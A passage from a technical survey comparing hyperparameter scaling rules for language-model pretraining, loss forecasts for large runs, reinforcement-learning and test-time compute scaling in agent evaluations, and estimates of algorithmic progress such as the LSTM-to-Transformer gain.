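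The rules are easier to compare at a fixed ratio of tokens (D) to parameters (N), where both grow as the square root of compute. The table gives the exponent on compute that each rule implies at a fixed ratio.

| Rule | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| Porian and colleagues | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| Li and colleagues (Step Law) | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| *ArchSpace* | −0.27 | 0.24 |
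| Bergsma and colleagues | set by μP | 0.19 |

Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the DeepSeek rule lowers the learning rate by a factor of 2.4, Step Law by 4.1 and the *ArchSpace* fit by 6.5. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training length, the DeepSeek rule gives a learning rate of 3.4 × 10^-4 with 17 million tokens per batch, while Step Law gives 1.8 × 10^-4 with 5 million. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, however, the DeepSeek rate is about half of Step Law's.

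Step Law's learning rate rises with D, whereas other results show longer runs favouring a lower rate. The difference comes largely from the batch size, which Step Law increases with D, because larger batches tolerate higher rates. If weight decay stays fixed, the τ rule implies that the best rate is proportional to b × N^−0.52 × D^−0.48. This falls with D at a constant batch size. With Step Law's growing batches it rises as D^0.09, which explains the sign of Step Law's exponent but not its full size.

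The rules agree better on τ than on the separate settings. Li and colleagues fixed weight decay at 0.1. Substituting that value and their two formulas into τ = b/(ηλD) gives about 3.2 × N^0.71/D^0.74, which is almost a function of tokens per parameter alone, as in *Power Lines*. At 20 tokens per parameter, both rules give a τ of about 0.2. If the loss depends mainly on τ, two rules can give quite different learning rates and batch sizes and still lead to similar losses.

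### How well the rules transferred

Li and colleagues tested Step Law on a model they had reserved for testing, with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, which they trained with 120 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The settings Step Law predicted gave a loss 0.09% above the best they found, compared with 0.37% for Porian and colleagues' rule and 0.93% for DeepSeek's. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, closing a 0.93% gap in loss at that size would take about a fifth more compute.

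The comparison favours Step Law because it was tested on the same training setup it was fitted to, in which the learning rate always decays to 10^-5. Li and colleagues found that decaying to a tenth of the peak instead, as many earlier studies did, lowers the best peak rate. Some of the older rules' error may therefore come from the schedule rather than a wrong exponent. Step Law also worked on other architectures and data. The settings it predicted gave a loss within 0.5% of the best for mixture-of-experts models with various sparsity levels, and within 0.25% for three other data mixtures, including one that was more than half computer code. But the test model is at the edge of the study's range of sizes and token counts, so it is weak evidence about runs thousands of times larger.

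Bergsma and colleagues checked their τ rule over a wider range. It correctly predicted the best τ for a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 30 tokens per parameter. Training it took about 1,000 times as much compute as training a 111-million-parameter model at a similar ratio. The loss depended on weight decay mainly when the batch was far from its best size. For a 610-million-parameter model at the best batch size, the default weight decay of 0.1 was as good as any other. With a batch 16 times as large, tuning weight decay lowered the loss from 2.755 to 2.733, while tuning the learning rate lowered it only to 2.754.

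Extending a rule downward can fail badly. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, trained models of 0.25 million to 2 million parameters, at least 29 times smaller than Step Law's smallest. Step Law's learning rate was too high in all 25 combinations of model size and token count in their main fit, by a median factor of four. In the first round of experiments, using Step Law's settings raised the loss by a median of 3.6%. A power law still described the best settings, and the best batch size was still independent of model size, but the exponents had changed:

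| | Step Law | Refit on tiny models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, power of N | −0.713 | −0.508 |
| Learning rate, power of D | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Batch size, power of D | 0.571 | 0.931 |

Model size is probably not the only reason the two rules disagree. Romanyukov and colleagues trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, while Li and colleagues used web text, mathematics and code with a vocabulary of 65,536. If size were the only reason, the rules should agree near 59 million parameters, the bottom of Step Law's range. At that size and 20 tokens per parameter, their batch sizes agree to within about 15%, but their learning rates differ by a factor of two. The refit also used one random seed per configuration, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

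Using Step Law's settings for pilots this small, alongside larger pilots that were well tuned, would make the fitted loss curve too steep.

### What an error in the exponent costs

A rule for settings is itself an extrapolation, so it has the same weakness as the scaling law it supports. If its exponent is wrong by ε, the setting will be off by a factor of r^ε when the model grows by a factor of r. For example, an error of 0.11 puts the learning rate off by a factor of 2.1 when the model grows a thousandfold. Errors of this size are plausible, since the 95% interval for the model-size exponent of 0.508 in the refit on tiny models runs from 0.41 to 0.61.

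Whether a factor of 2.1 matters depends on how sharply the large model's loss rises away from its best setting. In Fong and colleagues' measurements on models of up to 354 million parameters, it would add about 0.011 to the loss. If the same penalty applied at Chinchilla's budget, offsetting it would take about 30% more compute, because little reducible loss remains there. If sensitivity instead keeps falling with scale from 10^19 FLOP at the rate in the *ArchSpace* fit, the penalty shrinks to about 0.002, which 5% more compute would offset. Nobody has measured how sensitivity changes over that range, so the true penalty could lie between these two figures or outside them.

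A developer who doubts the exponent risks less by choosing a learning rate on the low side. In Porian and colleagues' largest model, a rate four times too high raised the loss more than twice as much as one four times too low. Bergsma and colleagues found a maximum learning rate above which the loss spiked and training did not recover.

Even a penalty of 0.011 can determine which method looks better, because it is larger than most of the differences between AdamW and Muon that Wen and colleagues measured at 1.2 billion parameters.

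### Searching along the cost frontier

A grid search uses much of its compute on poor settings. *Tune As You Scale* (Fetterman, Kitanidis and colleagues, 2023) introduced CARBS, a search method that concentrates instead on the runs that no run using less compute has beaten. CARBS tunes model size and token count along with the other settings, so it doesn't run a separate sweep at each compute budget.

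CARBS generates each new candidate by slightly altering the settings of a run on the frontier. One statistical model predicts the candidate's performance, another predicts its training time, and a third estimates the best performance so far for that amount of time. CARBS favours candidates that are expected to beat this estimate by the most, and avoids any that are likely to crash. It also occasionally repeats runs on the frontier, because a run that got there by luck would steer the search toward bad settings.

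Fetterman and colleagues used CARBS to tune 19 settings of a language model at once, training 340 models of 19 million to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 24 billion tokens. They sliced these runs into approximate IsoFLOP curves and got an allocation exponent of 0.50, the same as Hoffmann and colleagues found on the same dataset. A straight-line fit to the frontier gave 0.51 to 0.55. Because the search retuned the settings at every scale, the result supports the view that tuned pilots lead to an exponent near one half.

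The individual rules are much less certain than the allocation exponent because only 340 runs were used to fit rules for 19 settings. Fetterman and colleagues describe the data as quite noisy, and they did not train a larger language model to test the extrapolated settings. They still recommend careful manual scaling studies for anyone who needs confidence at larger scales.

*Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) picks the run that most reduces uncertainty in the fitted rule per unit of compute, which is usually a small run. The method found accurate rules with less than a tenth of the compute that grid search needed. But a rule fitted precisely to many small runs can still be wrong for large ones if the trend bends at larger scales.

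*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) points out that the power law is usually an assumption. It instead splits the data term of the loss formula into training steps and batch size, fits the expanded formula to many runs, and derives the best batch size from it. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) replaced the power law with flexible curves fitted to the Step Law runs, and found that the best batch size varied nonlinearly with the number of tokens. They gave these curves to a general-purpose statistical predictor and used it to choose settings for larger models. The extra loss from those settings, relative to the best settings tried, was 80% lower than with the same predictor without the curves.

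### A rule for repeated data

Keeping weight decay constant has also distorted scaling laws for models that train on the same text several times. Some earlier laws fitted this way predict that loss on a fixed dataset eventually rises with compute. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, attribute this to overfitting that stronger weight decay would have limited. They fitted power laws for learning rate and weight decay in terms of model size, the number of distinct tokens and the number of passes through the data. The best weight decay rose steeply with both model size and passes. When they used settings from these laws and averaged the predictions of several models, loss kept falling as compute grew.

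Their rule stayed near-optimal at 16 times the compute of the runs it was fitted to, and came within 0.01 nats of the best loss along every dimension they tested. Each of the older rules they compared fell outside that margin along at least one dimension. But a 16-fold extension is a mild test, because an exponent in compute that was wrong by 0.11 would put the setting off by a factor of only 1.4. Fong and colleagues' measurements for the learning rate suggest that an error of that size would add about 0.002 to the loss, too little to notice.

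Vegesna and colleagues extrapolate much farther. For a dataset of 5 trillion tokens and a budget of 10^29 FLOP, their scaling law recommends a total parameter count, summed over all the averaged models, about 7,000 times what Chinchilla's ratio gives. The comparison at 16 times the compute supports tuning weight decay for repeated data, but gives little support to a recommendation at 10^29 FLOP.

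### Forecasts for large runs

Developers cannot sweep the settings of their largest runs, so the main public evidence that extrapolation works comes from comparing the losses they predicted beforehand with the actual losses.

| Run | Basis of the forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Models with at most 1/10,000 of its compute | Close, but shown only on a plot |
| DeepSeek LLM, 67 billion parameters (2024) | Models with about 1/1,000 of its compute | Close, but shown only on a plot |
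| Delphi, 25 billion parameters (2026) | Models with at most 1/300 of its compute | Within 0.2% |
| Marin, 129 billion parameters (2026) | Forecast of 2.252 registered before launch | Lower loss than forecast |
| Marin, 535 billion parameters (2026) | Four smaller runs | Off by 0.058 on average early in training |

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of code by fitting a power law with a floor to small models trained in the same way. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using that run's results. DeepSeek forecast the performance of its 7- and 67-billion-parameter models from small runs whose settings came from its fitted rule. Both companies published their forecasts only after the outcomes were known, so outsiders could not tell how many other forecasts they had made.

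Marin, a project that trains language models in public, registers forecasts before it has the results. Its Delphi suite combines a recipe that sets the configuration for each compute budget with a scaling law fitted to the smaller models. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the law predicted the final loss of the largest model to within 0.2%. That model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, using about 10^23 FLOP. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 0.2% error in loss at that scale corresponds to about 8% of the compute.

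The 129-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters active for each token. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) includes an announcement by Percy Liang of the Marin team that the run's loss was lower than forecast. This is still a forecasting error, and it could mean that the large run was better tuned than the pilots or that the fitted curve was too flat.

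The forecast for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model has so far been less accurate. Li and Liu compared Marin's official scaling law with 14 measurements taken between about 4% and 15% of the way through training, and found an average error of 0.058 nats. Their own forecast had an average error of 0.022, but it also used the first five measurements from the run. When they used only the four smaller runs, their error rose to 0.079, so the advantage came from the early measurements. Losses this early depend partly on where the run is in its schedule, so they are a poor guide to how accurate the forecast of the final loss will be.

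A smooth forecast also assumes that the recipe remains stable. An earlier Marin model with 32 billion parameters reused an existing recipe and had far more loss spikes than the 8-billion-parameter version. According to Marin's retrospective, the team changed several settings during the run, including cutting the gradient-clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2, and later changed the attention layers. A scaling law fitted to stable small runs would not have predicted the loss spikes.

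Published forecasts are likely to be more accurate than typical ones. Laboratories have little reason to publish failed forecasts, and they may stop or restart a run whose loss rises above the predicted curve, so the forecast is never compared with a final loss. Registering forecasts in advance removes much of this bias, but the registered cases here all come from one project. Stated error ranges do not solve the problem either, because standard confidence intervals for scaling laws are too narrow beyond the fitted range of compute (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, *Conformalized Scaling Laws*).

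### Accurate forecasts without good tuning

An accurate loss forecast rules out some tuning errors. Suppose the Delphi team had frozen its recipe at the largest pilot budget, and the penalty had grown as in the invented example, at 0.02 nats per squared decade of compute. At 300 times that budget, the penalty would have been about 0.12 nats, roughly 30 times the error the team reported. The recipe therefore cannot have deteriorated that quickly, unless another error cancelled the penalty.

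A forecast can be exact even when every run is poorly tuned. If poor tuning raises the loss of the pilots and the large run equally, the forecast is still correct. If its effect grows as a power of compute, the fitted exponent accounts for it. Suppose the loss exponent would be 0.155 with good tuning but is 0.150 with the recipe used. Over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, the reducible loss ends up about 6% higher than it would with good tuning. A power law would still fit the pilots and predict the large run perfectly, although a better recipe would have reached the same loss with about 30% less compute.

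Researchers have to vary the settings of a large model to detect this kind of error, as Porian and colleagues did at 901 million parameters. No run in the table comes with a comparable sweep at its full budget, which would multiply the compute needed. A sweep at a hundredth of the final budget is more practical, since 20 such runs would together use a fifth as much compute as the final one. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the settings rule would then have to hold over only a tenfold increase in model size. Over that range, an exponent error of 0.11 would make the learning rate wrong by a factor of 1.3 and add about 0.001 to the loss.

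## Reinforcement learning and test-time compute: systems tuned for one budget per task

Developers keep tuning models after pretraining, often for a fixed amount of test-time compute per task, which can be used for longer reasoning, more tool use or repeated attempts. A developer who trains a model to reason within 16,000 tokens has chosen a training recipe for that limit, much as Kaplan and colleagues chose a warmup for one run length. If the model does no better with a limit of 32,000 tokens, more reasoning may not help with the test problems, or the model may be unable to use it.

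### Two agents whose curves cross

An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools such as a command line. In this invented example, an agent redesigned for every budget solves 35% of a set of tasks with 100,000 tokens per task, and 15 percentage points more for each tenfold increase. As with a frozen pretraining recipe, an agent run at a budget it wasn't designed for incurs a penalty, here 3 percentage points times the square of the gap between the two budgets, measured in factors of ten. Two agents have fixed designs. One is built for 100,000 tokens and submits its first plausible answer, while the other is built for 10 million and starts by taking notes and writing tests.

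| Tokens per task | Redesigned at each budget | Built for 100,000 | Built for 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| 1 million | 50% | 47% | 47% |
| 10 million | 65% | 53% | 65% |
| 100 million | 80% | 53% | 77% |

The true gain from each increase in compute is 15 points. A researcher who has only the short-run agent sees gains of 12, 6 and 0 points, and may conclude that compute stops helping at about 10 million tokens. A researcher who has only the long-run agent sees gains of 24, 18 and 12 points, which overstate the returns on average. The two agents' curves cross at a million tokens, so a comparison at a single budget can favour either agent.

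### How a token limit in training carries over into use

Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective as the expected reward with response length capped at H_train. An answer that would come after the cap gets no reward, so training favours responses that finish in time. With a larger budget at test time, the model may still stop early. If it continues past H_train, it is working from text longer than any it saw in training, and its reasoning often becomes repetitive.

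*e3* (2025) tested several reasoning models with 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times their training limits, and found virtually no gain between 16,000 and 32,000. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) forced a 7-billion-parameter model to continue by appending words such as "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. The best of three training methods did better than the others with two, four or six of these prompts, but its accuracy dipped at eight. Another method got worse throughout. In both studies, the models kept the same weights at every test budget.

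Wu and colleagues changed how the model uses a long budget. Their model reasons up to its usual limit, writes a short summary, discards the full reasoning and starts again from the summary. The total amount of reasoning can therefore grow while each stretch stays within the length the model was trained on. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Its accuracy on problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens at test time to nearly 70% with 512,000. On another set of olympiad-style problems, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% as the budget grew to 256,000. They did not retrain the model for the larger budgets, but they had designed the method to extend to them. Earlier methods that relied on special datasets and training schedules had usually stopped improving at 3 to 4 times the training limit.

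Other researchers have retrained a model for each limit. *RM-R1* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model, which grades other models' answers, at five limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens and tested each version at its own limit. This removes the mismatch between training and test lengths, but every version used the same hyperparameters, so some penalty could remain if the best learning rate depends on response length.

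*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) also varied the training limit, on mathematics problems. It tested each model both at its own training limit and with 4,096 tokens, to separate the effect of training from that of the test budget. On problems like those in training, the share solved at least once in ten attempts did not clearly improve beyond a training limit of 256 tokens. On unfamiliar problems, this share kept rising with the training limit, even when every model was tested with 4,096 tokens. A developer who chose the limit using only familiar problems would have set it too low for unfamiliar ones.

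### RL recipes that lead early and fall behind

The total compute for RL training is another budget for which a recipe can be right or wrong. DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how such runs scale. They fitted the pass rate R, the average share of attempts that succeed, with an S-shaped curve:

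R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Two invented recipes show why a short comparison can pick the wrong one. Both start at 0.25 and have B = 2. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 0.55 and makes half of its gain in 1,500 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 0.61 and needs 3,000 to make half of its gain. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the fast recipe leads 0.51 to 0.48. The curves cross at about 5,600 GPU-hours, and by 16,000 the slow recipe leads 0.60 to 0.55.

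Khatri and colleagues found crossings of this kind in real runs. Smaller batches did better at first, but larger ones overtook them. Small-batch runs also stopped improving on separate benchmarks while still improving on held-out training problems. Raising the generation length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the final pass rate. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, whereas many other choices mainly changed how fast the model learned.

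"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" did not retune its recipe at each compute budget. It compared most options on an 8-billion-parameter model at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones, and then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Each curve comes from a single run, measured every 100 steps, so its early points may have the same weakness as Kaplan and colleagues' intermediate losses.

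The forecasts were accurate. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched its progress up to 100,000 GPU-hours. As with pretraining, an accurate forecast does not show that the recipe was well tuned.

The fitted ceiling is less certain than that match suggests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, and each explained more than 99% of the variation on average. Extrapolation was reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics but less so in coding and planning, and the plateau usually appeared only late in training, after the point where most runs stop. When a line without a ceiling fits early results equally well, those results are weak evidence of where the ceiling is. Khatri and colleagues give an error margin of 0.02 for A, but they estimated it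 from three repeats of one recipe, so it covers random variation and not the choice of curve.

### Tillman's distinction

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) separates gains from test-time compute within the range used per task in training from gains beyond that range, which he calls *compute extrapolation*. If a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning improves up to that length and no further, it has test-time scaling without compute extrapolation. If it keeps improving at a million tokens, it has both.

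Taking the single largest training task as the boundary would make the measure depend on outliers, since a model learns little from one enormous task. Tillman instead defines a level N such that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used at most N FLOP each. He then proposes two measures. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The *slope* p compares the gain beyond N with what the earlier trend f would have given:

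score at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose the short-run agent in the table had an N of 100,000 tokens, and the earlier trend was 15 points per tenfold increase. At a million tokens it gains 12 points instead of 15, so p is 0.8. p falls to 0.6 at 10 million tokens and 0.4 at 100 million. The agent's score peaks at about 300 times N. Wu and colleagues' model was still improving at 32 times its nominal training limit, though the multiple depends on how one counts the summaries from earlier stretches that they reused in training.

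Tillman counts OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 among the models without compute extrapolation. He thinks laboratories began to master it only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects higher ceilings where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity, and believes many systems may have no absolute ceiling.

Outsiders can see when models began to benefit from much larger budgets, but they can't as easily tell whether those models are extrapolating, because laboratories rarely publish how much compute their models spent per task in training. A model that uses 50 million tokens well may be extrapolating far beyond its training, or its developer may have trained it on tasks of that length.

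### Evaluations with larger token budgets

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports a change at about the date Tillman gives. AISI and the security company Irregular compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets, while the older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

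AISI used a similar agent program for all the models and did not retrain any of them. The program included compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary so that a run can continue past the model's context window. AISI could not say how much of the gain came from the program and how much from the models. But because old and new models used similar programs, the difference between them probably comes largely from the models. AISI noted that results from METR, which evaluates AI agents, suggest the gains may not extend to all software tasks.

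A later study by AISI researchers, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covered more fields. It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It used one agent program with caps of 5 million to 30 million tokens, compaction, and up to 999 submissions per attempt. In one of two conditions, the model learned whether each submission was correct. AISI's summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the software tasks, but that on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

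McFadyen and colleagues did not retune the agent program at each budget. Their curves show cumulative success by tokens used, so the results for small budgets come from the early parts of runs that were allowed to continue. An agent built to finish within 1 million tokens might have scored higher at that point. If so, the measured gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens is larger than the gain between agents tuned for each budget, as it is for the long-run agent in the table. At large budgets, results from the simple program may understate what the models could do, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can get from a model.

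They also list ways an evaluation can produce a false plateau. A limit on turns or time may end the run while tokens remain, the agent may lose track of earlier work, or it may have only one chance to submit. In those cases a larger token budget changes little, even if the model could otherwise have used it.

The token cap itself affects long tasks most. AISI found that, on cybersecurity and software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs is roughly proportional to the time a skilled human needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. An eight-hour task therefore takes roughly four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. None of the models AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, which asks models to rebuild existing programs, a recent model used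 up to a billion tokens.

AISI measured the effect on the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its cybersecurity tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The cap also changes the apparent rate of progress, which affects forecasts. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI said in May 2026 that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, and that success rates without the lower cap were too high to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task in the suite.

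Models can use larger token budgets to take on larger tasks as well as to spend more compute on the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that cost per task rises partly because of these larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person. A curve of success against tokens over a mixed set of tasks combines the two effects. If long tasks simply need more steps, the curve can keep rising even when no single task benefits from extra thought.

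*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports a more limited version of the change. It found a plateau in every release period it examined. The largest useful token budget grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. These results fit a plateau that moves to larger budgets better than one that disappears. AISI, however, found that newer models gain more from the same increase in budget. The findings may differ because the two studies used different tasks and protocols, and neither study shows how far a plateau would move if developers retrained the models for longer runs.

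### Agents against human experts

In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, such as making a program run faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and about twice as high with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts.

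These curves cross as the invented agents' curves did, and the crossing is ambiguous in the same way. METR did not retrain the models for longer runs, so the agents' flatter curve partly reflects systems built for short ones. The experts' curve has a different problem. Their two-hour scores come from partway through eight-hour attempts, and someone with only two hours would probably have aimed for a quicker result, so the agents' early lead may be overstated.

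METR (2026) still judges that agents' scores level off sooner than people's on most tasks as budgets grow. It describes a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the largest budget at which an agent still matches a human given the same amount of money. An agent whose score levels off early has a short horizon even if it easily beats humans at small budgets. If a better design for long runs raised its scores, the horizon would lengthen without any change in the underlying model.

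### What a fair test would require

A fair test would vary the budget in training and the budget in use separately. Researchers could train copies of one model with limits of 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens, then test every copy at all four limits. The results would form a grid:

| Training limit | Test at 4,000 | Test at 16,000 | Test at 64,000 | Test at 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | matched | fixed design | fixed design | fixed design |
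| 16,000 | fixed design | matched | fixed design | fixed design |
| 64,000 | fixed design | fixed design | matched | fixed design |
| 256,000 | fixed design | fixed design | fixed design | matched |

If scores flatten along the rows but keep rising along the diagonal, the plateau comes from the design. If the diagonal flattens too, compute has probably stopped helping on those tasks. Each existing study fills part of such a grid. *RM-R1* covers a diagonal, *Beyond What Seems Necessary* covers a diagonal and one column, and Wu and colleagues cover a long row.

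Each copy would need its own search for the learning rate, batch size and other settings, with equal effort at every limit. The grid should also be repeated at two or more amounts of RL compute, because Khatri and colleagues' results imply that a copy trained with a long limit could lose to one trained with a short limit only because the comparison ended too early.

METR recommends telling both the humans and the agents being tested what their budget is and how their work will be scored, because a sensible plan for a day differs from one for a week. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. METR also warns that scores from partway through a long run match those from separate short runs only if the system's behaviour doesn't depend on how much time it expects to have. Researchers seldom know this in advance, so they should test each budget in separate runs, at least on a sample of tasks.

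Researchers should also redesign agent programs at each budget, including how they divide tokens between one long attempt and several short ones. Limits on turns, time and submissions should be loose enough that they don't end a run before the budget does. Feedback on correctness should match what the agent would get in real use, because repeated guessing against a perfect checker can look like better reasoning. The tasks must be long enough that the best system doesn't solve nearly all of them. The budget should count experiments and tool use as well as tokens, since an agent that optimises a training program may use more compute on test runs than on its own reasoning.

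People outside the laboratories can do most of this with agent programs, but they cannot retrain the weights of closed models. They could still tell whether a closed model's gains count as compute extrapolation if its developer published N, the per-task compute level that covers 99% of its training.

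## Estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts of frontier capability

Researchers estimate how quickly AI methods are improving by comparing old methods with new ones, so the estimates depend on how well they tuned each one. Forecasters combine these estimates with extrapolated scaling laws to predict what future systems will be able to do and when.

### The compute-equivalent gain as a function

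A statement such as "this method needs half the compute" is complete only if it holds at every budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., November 2025, later revised) therefore defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of the budget, f(C). Training with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old one on C FLOP. If f(10^20) is 10, the new method needs 10^19 FLOP to match what the old one achieves with 10^20.

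As with optimizers, the gain is constant if the two methods have equal loss exponents. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with the budget, which makes the new method a scale-dependent algorithm.

The gain from an algorithm can also shrink as compute grows. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, in more than 1,200 runs. PPO trains an extra network, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going, while GRPO has no critic. At small budgets the critic could save enough attempts to offset its extra compute, but at large budgets GRPO could match PPO with less compute.

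### Where a 22,000-fold gain might have come from

In 2024, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that training methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of that gain by undoing improvements one at a time. With each one removed, they measured how much more compute a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

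The individual gains were small. Moving the normalization layers to the start of each block multiplied efficiency by 1.87, using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent by 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. With all the changes together, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Transformers replaced. The total gain was still under 100× after adding published estimates for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models.

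Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7× instead of 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. Tuning may explain some of the shortfall, because in most of these tests they retuned only the learning rate, so an old component ran with other settings chosen for its replacement.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. Reducible loss fell as C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer, C^−0.089 for a "retro" one with older components, and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29× at 2.5. Extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gains are much larger:

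| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |
| All | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the gap. Commentators still quote totals above 20,000× from an earlier version of the paper.

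The 3.7× in the second row is the gain from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, so some of the measured algorithmic progress comes from removing a distortion that poor tuning helped cause. By the paper's formula, the gain is about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP and 18× at 10^24 FLOP. These figures assume that developers had followed Kaplan's law exactly, which nobody can confirm for most models.

If most gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. If developers trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute and invented nothing, their efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer. Someone training models at 10^16 FLOP would have seen a total efficiency gain of perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to a decade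 of better hardware.

### How firm the LSTM exponent is

The 352× estimate depends on the gap between two exponents, which Gundlach and colleagues measured on models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues found that tuning matters most at these sizes, so the LSTM's shallow slope could be partly due to a tuning error, although neither study tested this.

Gundlach and colleagues swept eight learning rates at each of 11 widths for every architecture, a more careful search than in many scaling studies. But each trial used only about one token per parameter, while the runs used for the scaling law had 40. By the empirical rules for longer runs, the sweep would choose a learning rate three to six times too high. They also fixed the batch size at about 16,000 tokens. Porian and colleagues' rule would set that batch size for a Transformer with one or two million parameters,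 and a batch about eight times as large for one with 29 million.

If these errors raised the loss equally for both architectures, the estimated gain would barely change. If they raised only the LSTM's loss, and by the same proportion at every size, the effect would be moderate. Lowering the LSTM's reducible loss by 5% at every size would roughly halve the compute it needs, and therefore the Transformer's advantage.

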